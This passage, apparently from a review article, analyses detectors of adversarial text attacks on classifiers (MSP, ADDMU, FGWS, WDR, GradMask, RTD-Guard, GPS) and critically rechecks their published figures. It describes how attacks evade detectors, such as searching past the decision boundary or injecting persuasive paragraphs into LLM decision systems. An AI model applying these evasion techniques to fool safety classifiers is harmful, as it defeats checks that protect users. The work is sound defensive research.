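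These losses are small on average, but individual cases can still fail. "Five decades" is a different claim from "five years", even if the topic of the news item stays the same.

The table shows the share of TextFooler's examples that each detector caught at a 10% false positive rate, with BERT as the victim.

| Share of attacks caught (%) | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary attack | 64.0 | 95.2 | 73.9 | 56.7 |
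| MSP, far-boundary attack | 31.2 | 82.0 | 66.0 | 26.8 |
| RDE, ordinary attack | 62.9 | 96.0 | 72.0 | 46.3 |
| RDE, far-boundary attack | 31.9 | 71.9 | 31.5 | 43.1 |

On ordinary attacks, MSP does at least as well as the more elaborate RDE. Across four attacks and four datasets, it caught more adversarial examples than RDE in nine of the 16 combinations and came within two points in six of the other seven. Yoo and colleagues did not compare RDE with MSP. Yin and colleagues suggest that detectors like RDE may only approximate the softmax probability, which would also explain why they fail on far-boundary examples.

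On those examples, MSP's detection rate roughly halves on SST-2 and SNLI but falls much less on AG News and Yelp. Outside SNLI, the classifier is at least 90% sure of every example, yet MSP still catches some. Its threshold must therefore be above 90%, because clean texts mostly score even higher. So these examples are only modestly far from the boundary. An attacker who required 99% confidence would presumably evade MSP more often, but Yin and colleagues did not test a stricter ε on these datasets.

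The result also depends on the victim model. When RoBERTa replaced BERT on AG News, the share of examples that MSP caught fell from 93.5% to 30.5%, possibly because RoBERTa's threshold was only just above 90% and most of the far-boundary examples scored above it.

Yin and colleagues overstate the failure of existing detectors on far-boundary examples when they say that these detectors do worse than random guessing. They compare F1 scores, such as RDE's 45.0% on SST-2, with a baseline of 50%, which a coin toss achieves by flagging half of all inputs. A random detector limited to a 10% false positive rate would catch 10% of attacks, for an F1 of only 16.7%. RDE's AUC on the same examples was 81.5%, also well above chance. A few results do come close to chance, though, such as MSP's 10.2% detection rate against a far-boundary version of a misspelling attack on SNLI.

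Yoo and colleagues had earlier run a similar test on IMDB, continuing TextFooler and PWWS past the boundary. RDE's AUC fell by about three to five points. For TextFooler on RoBERTa, continuing the attack raised the number of queries per review from 625 to 786. In Yin and colleagues' tests with TextFooler, RDE's AUC fell by 5.0 points on SST-2, 4.5 on AG News and 6.9 on Yelp. These drops are not so different from those on IMDB, although Yin and colleagues describe the problem as more severe.

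Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, since AUC includes thresholds that flag too many clean texts to be practical. On Yelp, the change that lowered RDE's AUC by 6.9 points also cut its detection rate from 72.0% to 31.5%. The detection rate is the relevant measure for an operator with a fixed limit on false alarms.

### Uncertainty behind a confident label

Yin and colleagues argue that a classifier can be uncertain about a text even when it gives one label a high probability. Their detector, ADDMU, checks for two signs of this uncertainty.

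Model uncertainty measures how much the prediction varies when parts of the network are missing. Many networks train with dropout, a technique that sets a random share of their internal values to zero at each step so that they do not rely too heavily on any of them. Normally, dropout is off after training. ADDMU leaves it on at a rate of 20% and runs the same text through the classifier ten times. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of label *i* in run *j*, *p̄*ᵢ is its average over the *N* runs and *K* is the number of labels, then

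MU(*x*) = (1/*K*) Σᵢ (1/*N*) Σⱼ (*p*ᵢⱼ − *p̄*ᵢ)².

If three runs on a two-label task give the top label 95%, 70% and 90%, the average is 85% and MU is about 0.012. Three runs of exactly 85% would have the same average but an MU of zero.

Data uncertainty is the random-masking score described earlier, the average confidence that the classifier loses over *M* masked copies of the text. If *y* is the originally predicted label and *x*ⱼ is the *j*-th copy, then

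DU(*x*) = (1/*M*) Σⱼ (1 − *p*_y(*x*ⱼ)).

If the classifier's confidence in that label is 95%, 90%, 60% and 35% on four masked copies, DU is 0.30. For sentiment and topic tasks, ADDMU uses 100 copies, 25 each at masking rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. For SNLI, it uses 25 copies at 10%.

The two numbers are on different scales, so ADDMU converts each to a p-value, which here is the share of clean texts with an uncertainty at least as high. It then multiplies the p-values. If they are independent on clean text, Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values, turns their product *q* into a combined p-value of

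*q* × (1 − ln *q*).

Suppose only 4% of clean texts have model uncertainty as high as a given text's, and only 5% have data uncertainty as high. The product is 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, and the combined p-value is 0.002 × (1 + 6.21), or about 0.014, a fairly strong signal from two mildly unusual values.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because both numbers come from the same text and classifier, and a clean text near the boundary will probably score high on both. The final version of ADDMU also averages the model uncertainty over ten masked copies, which ties it more closely to the data uncertainty. In the extreme case where the two p-values are always equal, their product is 0.002 or less whenever each is at most √0.002, or about 0.045. About 4.5% of clean texts would then be flagged, roughly three times the stated 1.4%.

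This dependence does little harm to the published results, because Yin and colleagues do not rely on the combined p-value as a probability. They use it to rank texts and set the threshold so that 10% of clean texts exceed it, whatever the correlation. Dependence matters more if an operator treats 0.014 as a probability. It also limits how much combining can help, because a second reading that always agrees with the first adds no information.

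The results for TextFooler on BERT show how much each part contributes:

| Share of attacks caught (%) | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty, ordinary attack | 51.9 | 82.0 | 71.7 | 65.1 |
| Model uncertainty, far-boundary attack | 54.4 | 90.7 | 70.7 | 60.2 |
| Data uncertainty, ordinary attack | 60.6 | 98.9 | 76.3 | 59.6 |
| Data uncertainty, far-boundary attack | 55.4 | 97.2 | 70.1 | 31.6 |
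| ADDMU, ordinary attack | 67.1 | 99.2 | 78.7 | 68.9 |
| ADDMU, far-boundary attack | 62.0 | 97.5 | 72.8 | 53.6 |

(A second table in the paper has 59.4% instead of 62.0% for far-boundary attacks on SST-2, without an explanation.)

On SST-2, ADDMU catches twice as many far-boundary examples as MSP, but only about three points more of the ordinary ones. It is therefore mostly useful against an attacker who keeps searching. Across all attacks, datasets and measures, ADDMU gave the best result in 70 of 96 comparisons with its two parts. On SNLI, however, random masking works poorly on far-boundary examples, which makes ADDMU less effective than model uncertainty alone.

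ADDMU also takes much more computation than MSP. The masked copies alone require 100 extra passes through the classifier, and dropout adds more. A customer who reaches the classifier through an interface could compute the data uncertainty from the returned probabilities, but usually could not switch dropout on. ADDMU does not train on adversarial examples, but Yin and colleagues used 100 attacked texts per dataset to choose its settings, so it might do somewhat worse against an unknown attack.

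It would help to test ADDMU on clean texts from other datasets and against attacks designed to lower the uncertainties it measures. All the clean texts came from the dataset used to train the victim classifier, so it's unknown how often ADDMU flags innocent texts from elsewhere. The far-boundary attack was designed only to raise the classifier's ordinary confidence, not to lower either uncertainty.

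### Missed attacks that really changed the label

ADDMU caught only 45.9% of BAE's ordinary examples on SST-2. Yin and colleagues suspected that some of the examples it missed were not adversarial, because the attack had changed the correct label. They asked crowd workers to label attacked texts as positive or negative and counted how often the answer differed from the original label.

| Texts whose sentiment had changed for human readers (%) | Among those caught | Among those missed |
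|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 12.9 | 36.0 |
| SST-2, BAE | 13.6 | 59.7 |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21.1 | 41.1 |
| Yelp, BAE | 22.9 | 42.5 |

In one of the missed texts, BAE had changed a remark that new movies have "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". A classifier that switches from positive to negative here is right, so its confidence is unsurprising and there is no error for a detector to find.

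If the relabelled texts are typical, a rough correction raises ADDMU's detection rates. Of every 1,000 BAE examples on SST-2, ADDMU catches 459, of which about 397 kept their sentiment, and misses 541, of which about 218 kept their sentiment. Only the examples that kept their sentiment are really adversarial, so ADDMU catches about 397 of 615 adversarial examples, or about 65% instead of 45.9%. The same calculation for TextFooler gives 74% instead of 67.1%.

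The sum also implies that the sentiment had changed for human readers in about 39% of all the BAE examples on SST-2 and about 21% of the TextFooler examples. The TextFooler figure agrees well with what Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators found. Some of these apparent changes must be noise, though, since the same annotators also disagreed with the labels of some unaltered texts.

This bias affects the scores of all detectors and purifiers on these benchmarks. It probably affects methods that use confidence the most, because a text that has truly become negative should get a confident negative label. MSP's 45.1% on the same BAE examples is therefore likely an underestimate.

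The finding also complicates the results on far-boundary examples. A search that continues until the classifier is 90% sure a review is negative will favour words that make the review more negative, and some of those words will convince a human reader too. If so, part of MSP's fall from 64.0% to 31.2% on SST-2 comes from texts that should not have been flagged. The effect seems small, since ratings of preserved meaning fell by only 0.06 points. Relabelling the far-boundary examples would test this directly, but Yin and colleagues did not report doing so.

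### Confidence thresholds in newer systems

Automated services now commonly use confidence thresholds, usually to decide which answers a person should check. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this arrangement on typed decision models, which are language models that answer a question by choosing from a fixed set of options and returning a probability. They are in effect classifiers whose task the user can define at run time. The best known is Jev, from TypeSafe. A typical service carries out Jev's answer if its confidence is at least 0.8.

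Hu and colleagues used twelve kinds of attack, from misspellings to inserted commands. They had language models review every altered input and kept only those whose correct answer was unchanged. The figures below cover questions that Jev had at first answered correctly and with enough confidence.

| Jev's answers (%) | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the 0.8 threshold | 99.4 | 58.7 |
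| Wrong, among those | 0 | 23.5 |

Multiplying the two figures for attacked inputs gives 13.8%, the share that led to a wrong action with no human check. Another 41.3% went to a person, including inputs that the classifier still labelled correctly but with less confidence. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced errors to 7.9% of accepted answers, or about 3% of all attacked inputs, but sent 62% of attacked inputs to a person.

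Synonym swaps were among the weakest attacks and flipped only 9.1% of Jev's correct answers, so the word-level attacks that easily fool BERT are much less effective here. Adding a paragraph that argued for a wrong answer, without giving any command, flipped 77.2%. Of the answers that still passed the confidence threshold, 81.6% were wrong. In one case, a customer asked how many disposable virtual cards they could make per day. When the added paragraph argued that the answer must be the account balance, Jev chose "balance" instead of "limit" with a confidence of at least 0.96.

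In these attacks, Hu and colleagues' search found many confident errors, although it was not designed to target them and stopped soon after the answer became wrong. An argument can move a model well past the decision boundary in one step. The assumption that stopping early leaves low confidence comes from word-swap attacks, where each swap moves the text only a little.

Training for better calibration did not help either. Two versions of a small open model differed only in an added stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve calibration, and the attacks flipped 45.7% of the correct answers of both. Among other models, confidence on the same inputs varied. Kev-4B's confidence fell on many of them, so only 2.5% ended in a wrong automatic action, while Decider-4B's confidence stayed high and the figure reached 33.3%. An operator would have to measure how attacks affect each model's confidence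 before relying on a threshold.

General-purpose chatbots often return no probabilities, so some applications ask them to state their confidence in words or as a number. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that stated confidence matched accuracy poorly even before an attack, and that for GPT-4 the mismatch usually grew afterwards. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) treats stated confidence as a new route for attacks, since an attacker who cannot see a model's probabilities can ask for its confidence and use the answers to guide the search for adversarial inputs.

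## Watching confidence shift when suspicious words are removed

A classifier's confidence in a text is a weak signal of an attack if the attacker kept searching for a confident wrong label. Changing the text and measuring how far the classifier's confidence drops gives a detector more information. ADDMU does this with random masks and needs many copies of each text. Other detectors change only the words that an attacker is most likely to have planted.

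If *c* is the label the classifier gives to the input *x*, and *x*′ is the changed text, the basic measure is the drop in confidence in that label,

*f*(*x*)_c − *f*(*x*′)_c.

In an adversarial text, the wrong label depends on the planted words, so the classifier's confidence in that label should drop sharply when they are removed. A clean text should have enough other evidence to keep its label. But a clean text's label may also depend on a few words, such as "wonderful" in a short review, and a detector that removes those will raise a false alarm.

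### Replacing rare words

Mozes and colleagues based FGWS on the observation that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. They counted how often each word occurred in the classifier's training texts and averaged the logarithms of the counts. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDB, the average was 6.9 (about 990 occurrences) for the words it replaced and 4.4 (about 80 occurrences) for the substitutes.

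The gap was even wider, 7.6 against 3.4, when they replaced random words with random synonyms. It therefore seems to come mainly from the synonym lists, since most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself. A rare word may show that somebody has swapped a synonym, but it may also come from a writer with a large vocabulary. FGWS therefore checks how the classifier reacts:

1. Find every word that occurs less often in the training texts than a set threshold.
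2. For each one, collect its WordNet synonyms and its neighbours in a set of word embeddings. Substitute the most frequent of these if it is more common than the word in the text.
3. Classify the original and the changed text, and flag the input if confidence in the original label falls by more than a second threshold.

In one example, RoBERTa classified "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa classified the result as negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS happened to restore both original words, so confidence in "negative" fell to 0.1%.

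With RoBERTa as the target model, FGWS caught 76.4% of the adversarial examples PWWS generated on IMDB and wrongly flagged 9.3% of clean texts. On SST-2 it caught 65.6% and wrongly flagged 11.4%. The substitutions also work as purification, raising accuracy on the attacked IMDB texts from 41.0% to 75.4% while lowering accuracy on clean texts by only 0.2 points.

FGWS does much worse when the substitutes don't come from WordNet. In *GradMask*, Moon, Joty and Chi (2022) measured its AUC on IMDB at 90.9% against PWWS but only 66.6% against BAE. They suggest that FGWS does well against PWWS because both use WordNet. BAE's masked language model also tends to suggest common words.

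An attacker could avoid rare words on purpose. When Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as frequent as the original words, the attacks became much less effective because fewer substitutes were available. But Moon and colleagues found that attacks can still succeed without rare words. They trained classifiers that received only the most frequent 10% of the vocabulary, with every other word replaced by a mask, and PWWS still cut RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB from 95.2% to 7.6%.

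They conclude that frequent words are enough to fool a classifier. However, about a third of the substitutes in that test were outside the permitted vocabulary, so the classifier received them as masks. PWWS was therefore partly deleting words, and FGWS might have put common synonyms back in those places. In a more direct test by Wang and colleagues, FGWS did poorly when the attacker could also query the detector, possibly because the attacker kept to frequent words.

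### Deleting every word in turn

A detector can avoid guessing which words are suspicious by testing them all. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, introduced WDR, or word-level differential reaction. It replaces each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and records how far the original label is still ahead. If *f* now gives the classifier's raw scores and *x*∖*x*ᵢ is the text without word *i*, then

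WDR(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*x*∖*x*ᵢ)_c − max over *y* ≠ *c* of *f*(*x*∖*x*ᵢ)_y.

A negative value means that removing the word changed the label. The table shows some values for a review that called a film "absolutely the worst trash" and "a sick joke". The attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", which turned the label from negative to positive.

| Word removed | Original review | Attacked review |
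|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

With two labels, a lead of 4.02 is a confidence of 98.2%, so a detector that used only confidence could easily have accepted the attacked review. Removing either planted word restores the correct label. The wrong label is also sensitive to the removal of "absolutely", a word the attacker did not change. Removing it cuts confidence to about 69%, while removing it from the original review makes almost no difference.

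Mosca and colleagues sort the values for each text and pass them to XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They trained it on 1,500 clean IMDB reviews and 1,500 that PWWS had altered to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Only the first few sorted values had much influence on its decisions, which makes sense if two or three substitutions are enough for most attacks.

The trained detector transferred well to other settings. Its F1 was 92.1% in its training setting, 94.2% against TextFooler, 88.0% against BAE and 93.1% on AG News. FGWS beat WDR in only five of 28 comparisons, all involving PWWS, which fits Moon and colleagues' explanation about WordNet.

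On a set of short film reviews, WDR's F1 fell to 74.1%. It still caught 85.1% of the attacks, so the main problem was false alarms. Mosca and colleagues point out that the prediction for a short clean review may depend on one or two words, just as it does for an attacked one.

They also suggest lowering the detector's threshold where a missed attack would be disastrous. On IMDB, this raised the share of attacks caught from 95.2% to 98.4%, but also the share of clean texts wrongly flagged from 10.5% to 17.7%. If one input in a hundred were adversarial, the change would catch about three more attacks in every 10,000 inputs and add about 710 false alarms.

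Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextDefense*, also delete words one at a time, but they use a formula instead of a trained detector. If *s*ᵢ is the confidence lost when word *i* is missing, the score is

*H* = −Σᵢ |*s*ᵢ| log |*s*ᵢ|.

The score is high when many words each have a moderate influence. A single word whose removal lowers confidence by 0.9 adds only about 0.09 to the score, while ten words that each lower it by 0.2 add 3.2 in total. Shen and colleagues found that clean texts tend to have few or no influential words, whereas in attacked texts even irrelevant words are influential.

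On Amazon product reviews with BERT, TextDefense reached an AUC of 97.5% against TextFooler, but its performance depends heavily on attacks stopping early. When Shen and colleagues continued three attacks until the correct label's probability was below 20%, the average AUC was about 91%, and it fell to 64% when they continued until the probability was below 2%.

They argue that such extreme examples are no longer convincing because a grammar model accepted only 22% to 33% of them. But the model had accepted fewer than half of the examples made with the 20% limit, so those texts were already poor. TextFooler still succeeded on 76% of its targets under the strictest limit, though it had to change 23% of the words instead of 13%.

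### Following the gradient

GradMask avoids most of these queries by choosing the words with the largest gradients, the same ranking that GradMLMD uses. It masks the top one to three words all at once, producing a text *m*, and scores the input by

*w* = (*f*(*x*)_c − *f*(*m*)_c)².

Moon and colleagues say that squaring makes large changes stand out. Without it, AUC on IMDB fell from 95.5% to 71.2%. But squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so it could not have affected AUC unless some of the changes were negative. Masking must therefore have made the classifier more confident in its label for many of the attacked texts. Moon and colleagues do not explain why, and this seems to conflict with the idea that masking removes support for the wrong label.

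GradMask's advantage over plain confidence (MSP) is clearest when a system must catch nearly all attacks. The table shows results for PWWS attacks on RoBERTa.

| | MSP | GradMask |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, IMDB (%) | 92.2 | 95.4 |
| AUC, AG News (%) | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| AUC, SST-2 (%) | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| Clean texts flagged to catch 95% of attacks, IMDB (%) | 34.4 | 8.6 |
| Clean texts flagged to catch 95% of attacks, AG News (%) | 24.6 | 9.3 |
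| Clean texts flagged to catch 95% of attacks, SST-2 (%) | 58.9 | 38.5 |

The number of masks varied between datasets and attacks, and a defender would not know which number suits an unknown attack. This probably matters little, because on IMDB and AG News the AUC hardly changed between one mask and three.

The gradient identifies many of the planted words but also misses many. With RoBERTa, GradMask's top five choices included 72% of the planted words on IMDB and 49% on AG News. With DistilBERT, the figures were 48% and 32%.

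Moon and colleagues also tried masking each word in turn and selecting the one that changed confidence most, instead of using the gradient to choose the word. On 100 pairs of clean and attacked texts from each dataset, this lowered AUC from 96.1% to 62.4% on IMDB and from 94.0% to 73.7% on AG News. The search found a highly influential word in clean texts too. For clean AG News texts, the average squared change was 0.41, compared with about 0.03 when they used the gradient.

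This comparison suggests that GradMask works partly because the gradient often fails to identify the word that most affects the prediction on a clean text. WDR also tests every word, but its trained detector can learn how clean and attacked texts differ across several words instead of relying on the largest change.

### Why gradients also pick out meaningful words

A gradient shows which words matter to the classifier's label. These are often the planted words in an attacked text, but in a clean review they may be the words that carry its opinion, such as "wonderful" or "boring". Zhu and colleagues call this signal entanglement. The gradient alone doesn't show whether a word is influential because of its meaning or because an attacker put it there.

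The attacker has an advantage because the detector may rank words differently. TextFooler ranks words by their importance to the correct label, but the detector receives a text that is already misclassified and must rank words by their importance to the wrong label.

More masks make the problem worse. Zhu and colleagues found that GradMask's F1 dropped as they added masks, mainly because the classifier began to mislabel clean texts. Moon and colleagues saw little sign of this with up to three masks. On IMDB, the average score for clean texts rose only from 0.028 with one mask to 0.043 with three, while the average for attacked texts rose from 0.32 to 0.60. A review of a couple of hundred words can evidently keep its label after losing three important words.

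Moon and colleagues also tested GradMask on WinoGrande, a set of sentences with an ambiguous reference that one or two words resolve. If those words are masked, the classifier has no others to rely on. GradMask's AUC was only 60.8%, though MSP did even worse, with 52.5%. The classifier was right only 72% of the time, which probably contributed to the poor result.

### Finding words that look replaced

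RTD-Guard looks for words that don't fit their context, whether or not they affect the label. Zhu and colleagues use, without further training, the discriminator from ELECTRA, a language model whose training resembles an attack. In that training, a generator network receives sentences with about 15% of the words hidden and fills the gaps with plausible words. The discriminator, a second network, then judges whether each token is original or replaced. This task is called replaced token detection, which gives RTD-Guard its name.

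For each input, the detector works as follows:

1. The discriminator gives every token a probability of having been replaced.
2. RTD-Guard masks the *k* tokens with the highest probabilities. By default, *k* is five.
3. The victim classifier labels the original text *x* and the masked text *x*ᵐ. If *c* is the label of the original, the score is *S* = (*f*(*x*)_c − *f*(*x*ᵐ)_c)².
4. RTD-Guard flags the input if *S* is above a threshold. The default of 0.09 corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3.

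The formula is the same as GradMask's, so the main difference between the two is how they choose the words.

In one example, a news item describes the Dutch cyclist Leontien Zijlaard-van Moorsel wiping away a tear after winning an Olympic gold medal. The classifier labelled the original as sports with a confidence of 0.99. After TextFooler changed 11 words, the classifier labelled it as science and technology with a confidence of 0.63. RTD-Guard masked five of the substitutes, and the label returned to sports at 0.98. Confidence in science and technology therefore fell from 0.63 to at most 0.02, a drop of at least 0.61. This gives a score of at least 0.61² = 0.37, about four times the threshold.

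The other six substitutes remained, including "decorating" for "medal" and "routing bicycles" for "road cycling". Disrupting part of the attack was enough, as with mask-and-refill purification.

The discriminator also flags odd tokens unrelated to an attack. In a news item about a Russian orphan, RTD-Guard masked the planted "Clockwork" but also used two of its masks on punctuation left over from a web page. This did no harm, since the label doesn't depend on stray punctuation. Zhu and colleagues argue that the least natural tokens in clean text are usually names, rare terms or connecting words, and that masking them therefore rarely removes the main meaning. This is less obvious for a news classifier, because a name can reveal the topic, but the rest of the item usually does too.

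Zhu and colleagues then compared versions of the detector that selected the same words but treated them differently. The table gives the share of attacks on AG News that each version caught at a 10% false positive rate.

| Share of attacks caught (%) | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TextFooler, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 100 |
| Replace with an "unknown word" marker | 97.8 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 100 |
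| Delete | 97.6 | 96.2 | 97.1 | 96.3 |
| Refill with a language model | 97.5 | 97.4 | 95.2 | 100 |

All four versions detect attacks about equally well, so finding the suspicious words appears to matter more than restoring them. This conflicts with the manifold argument that Zhang and colleagues make for refilling. Refilled texts look more natural than masked ones, but refilling did not improve RTD-Guard's detection.

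MLMD lost a few points without refilling, but the two results are compatible if refilling mainly prevents false alarms. RTD-Guard needs refilling less because it mostly masks words that matter little in a clean text.

The experiment doesn't show how much the choice of words matters, because it has no version that masks five random words. Yin and colleagues' random masking did about as well as RTD-Guard against TextFooler on AG News, although it used 100 masked copies and RTD-Guard uses one. Choosing the right words may matter more for saving queries than for reaching a high detection rate.

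A smaller discriminator is enough for some attacks. With a discriminator of 14 million parameters instead of 335 million, RTD-Guard still caught 96.1% of TextFooler's examples on AG News, but its detection rate against BAE dropped from 98.1% to 90.9%. BAE's substitutes are harder to spot because they come from a masked language model and fit their context better. They also closely resemble the replacements ELECTRA was trained on, which may be why the large version detects them so well.

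RTD-Guard did best in most comparisons with six other detectors, but all the texts were news items or fairly long reviews. Five masks would hide almost a third of a 16-word SST-2 sentence. Zhu and colleagues left out misspellings, arguing that spell-checkers often catch them. They also note that the method needs a discriminator trained on the language of the input.

### Measuring the embedding instead of confidence

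Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), which Tuck and Verma presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tracks the text's embedding instead of the classifier's confidence. It averages the vectors in the classifier's last layer to get an embedding *e* of the whole text. It then masks the 20 words with the largest gradients one at a time and computes

*s*ₖ = 1 − (*e* · *ẽ*ₖ) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*ẽ*ₖ‖),

where *ẽ*ₖ is the embedding with word *k* masked. The result is 0 if the embedding keeps its direction and grows as it turns away. The small neural network that makes the decision receives both the sensitivities and the gradient sizes, in the order of the words.

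Tuck and Verma's theory is that planted words are unusually sensitive. In their illustration, an attack changes "awful" to "terrible" in "The film was severely awful". Masking "terrible" gives a sensitivity of 0.028, twice the 0.014 for "awful", while "film" and "severely" stay at about 0.01. Their averages over three datasets, three attacks and two classifiers look different:

| How GPS chose the words | Clean texts | Adversarial texts | Average ratio |
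|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.93 |
| At random | 0.013 | 0.026 | 1.88 |

These figures combine planted and untouched words. If only the planted words were unstable, selecting words by gradient should give a much higher average than selecting them at random, because it finds more of the planted words. Suppose a 100-word text has six planted words and the other 94 are as stable as words in a clean text, with a sensitivity of 0.013. For a random selection to average 0.026, the planted words would have to average about 0.23. If five of the six were then among the top 20 words by gradient, those 20 would average about 0.067, more than twice what Tuck and Verma measured.

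The untouched words in an adversarial text must therefore be more sensitive than those in a clean one. This agrees with the effect of removing "absolutely" in Mosca and colleagues' example and with Shen and colleagues' finding that irrelevant words become influential. Tuck and Verma themselves call instability an intrinsic property of adversarial examples, and that description fits their data better than the claim about planted words. Reporting the sensitivities of planted and untouched words separately would show how much the planted words add.

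However, the choice of words did matter for detection. The table shows accuracy with RoBERTa on equal numbers of clean and attacked texts. The last column is for a detector that measures how sharply a small shift in the input's embeddings can raise the classifier's loss.

| Detection accuracy (%) | GPS, random words | GPS, gradients | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 71.7 | 84.5 | 83.7 |
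| AG News, TextFooler | 77.5 | 88.7 | 87.4 |
| AG News, DeepWordBug | 78.1 | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| IMDB, BERT-Attack | 74.1 | 84.5 | 87.3 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 84.6 | 91.9 | 88.8 |
| IMDB, DeepWordBug | 93.6 | 95.8 | 85.9 |
| Yelp, BERT-Attack | 69.4 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 77.4 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Yelp, DeepWordBug | 78.1 | 92.7 | 89.5 |

Choosing words by gradient instead of at random improved accuracy by 2 to 15 points. Better word choice may explain some of this gain, but the random version also gave every chosen word the same importance, which left the neural network with only half its information. On IMDB with DeepWordBug, choosing words at random already gave 93.6% accuracy, so finding the misspelled words was hardly necessary.

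Tuck and Verma report that GPS is over 85% accurate, which is true on average. Its accuracy fell below 85% in five of the 18 tests, all with BERT-Attack, and was lowest on IMDB with DeBERTa, at 75.5%. In all six tests with BERT-Attack, at least one of the two rival detectors did better, though sometimes only slightly.

GPS transferred well between datasets. A version trained on Yelp had an F1 of 87.8% on IMDB, compared with 88.3% on Yelp. Moving from RoBERTa to DeBERTa lowered F1 by about six points, while the reverse move didn't lower it. The worst result came from training on DeepWordBug's misspellings and testing on BERT-Attack, where F1 fell from 94.3% to 64.9%. Training on BERT-Attack and testing on DeepWordBug gave 86.2%, so a defender who can train on only one attack should choose a difficult one.

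### What each method needs

Most of these detectors are practical only if the defender has a certain kind of access. In the table, *n* is the number of words in the text.

| Method | Gradients or internal values | Adversarial examples | Classifier runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | No | To set the frequency threshold | 2 |
| WDR | No | To train the detector | *n* + 1 |
| TextDefense | No | To set the threshold | *n* + 1, or 3 with a sample of two words |
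| GradMask | Gradients | No | 2, plus a backward pass |
| RTD-Guard | No | No | 2, plus one run of ELECTRA |
| GPS | Both | To train the detector | 21, plus a backward pass |

Zhu and colleagues list FGWS among the methods that need no adversarial examples, but Mozes and colleagues chose its frequency threshold by attacking their validation texts. FGWS also needs word counts from the classifier's training data, which a company may not share. A customer could count words in similar public texts instead, but would probably lose some accuracy.

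Anyone who can query the classifier can generate the adversarial examples needed by running a published attack on it. For WDR on IMDB, however, generating 1,500 examples at more than a thousand queries each would take over a million queries. Each new review would then need about 200 more, compared with two for RTD-Guard.

None of the six methods works if the classifier returns only a label, since they all need confidence scores, raw scores or internal values. A customer with such a classifier could still use MLMD.

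## Measuring and correcting distance from natural text

A detector can also leave the text unchanged and check whether its embedding lies in the region where embeddings of natural texts usually fall. This takes one pass through the classifier and doesn't require guessing which words an attacker changed. A model that has learned where that region is can also move an embedding back into it before the classifier assigns a label.

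### The off-manifold conjecture

BERT represents a text as a vector of 768 numbers, but the vectors for natural texts occupy only a small part of the space of possible vectors. This part is called the manifold, and it is like a crumpled sheet of paper in a room. Locating a point on the sheet within the room takes three numbers, but the sheet itself has only two dimensions and leaves most of the room empty.

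The off-manifold conjecture is that adversarial examples leave the manifold of natural text. Training fits a classifier's decision boundary to natural texts but does little to constrain it elsewhere, so a small step off the manifold may be enough to cross the boundary.

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, trace the conjecture to Tanay and Griffin's 2016 work on images. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector on it. They estimated the density of training images around a new image's vector in the classifier's last hidden layer. Combined with a measure of the classifier's uncertainty, this estimate gave an AUC of 92.6% on handwritten digits. The harmless images in the test included some with random noise, so detecting that an image had been altered was not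 enough.

To test the conjecture on text, Nguyen and Luu trained a generator to produce embeddings like those of natural texts. If *t* is a text's embedding and *t̂* is the closest match the generator finds, the distance to the manifold is

*d*(*t*) = ‖*t* − *t̂*‖.

They computed this distance for unseen IMDB reviews, for the same reviews after BERT-Attack had altered them, and for versions in which random synonyms replaced an equal share of the words. The attacked reviews had clearly larger distances than the originals, whether the embeddings came from BERT, RoBERTa or XLNet, a similar language model. The randomly altered reviews had almost the same distances as the originals.

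The random swaps show that not every change of wording pushes a text off the manifold. But they also differ from attacks in that they seldom change the label. The embeddings feed a sentiment classifier, which works best when positive and negative reviews form separate groups. A review that is hard to classify would fall between the groups, far from both, even if it came from an ambivalent critic rather than an attacker.

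The experiment therefore shows that BERT-Attack's successful attacks lie far from typical reviews, but it does not show that unnatural wording is the reason. A fourth group of clean reviews with equally low classifier confidence would have been useful.

### Detection by density

The simplest way to measure how unusual an embedding is would be its straight-line distance from the average of the training texts. This ignores the shape of the cloud that those texts form. The Mahalanobis distance takes the shape into account:

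*D*(*z*) = √((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)),

where *z* is the embedding and *μ* is the average. *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9. The training texts then form a narrow diagonal band. For a point (*a*, *b*), the formula becomes

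*D*² = (*a*² − 1.8*ab* + *b*²) / 0.19.

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the centre, and none of their coordinates is unusual by itself. But (1, 1) lies along the band and has a Mahalanobis distance *D* of 1.03, while (1, −1) lies across it and has a distance of 4.47. If the cloud is Gaussian (bell-shaped), the density at a point is proportional to exp(−*D*²/2), so it is about 13,000 times lower at (1, −1) than at (1, 1).

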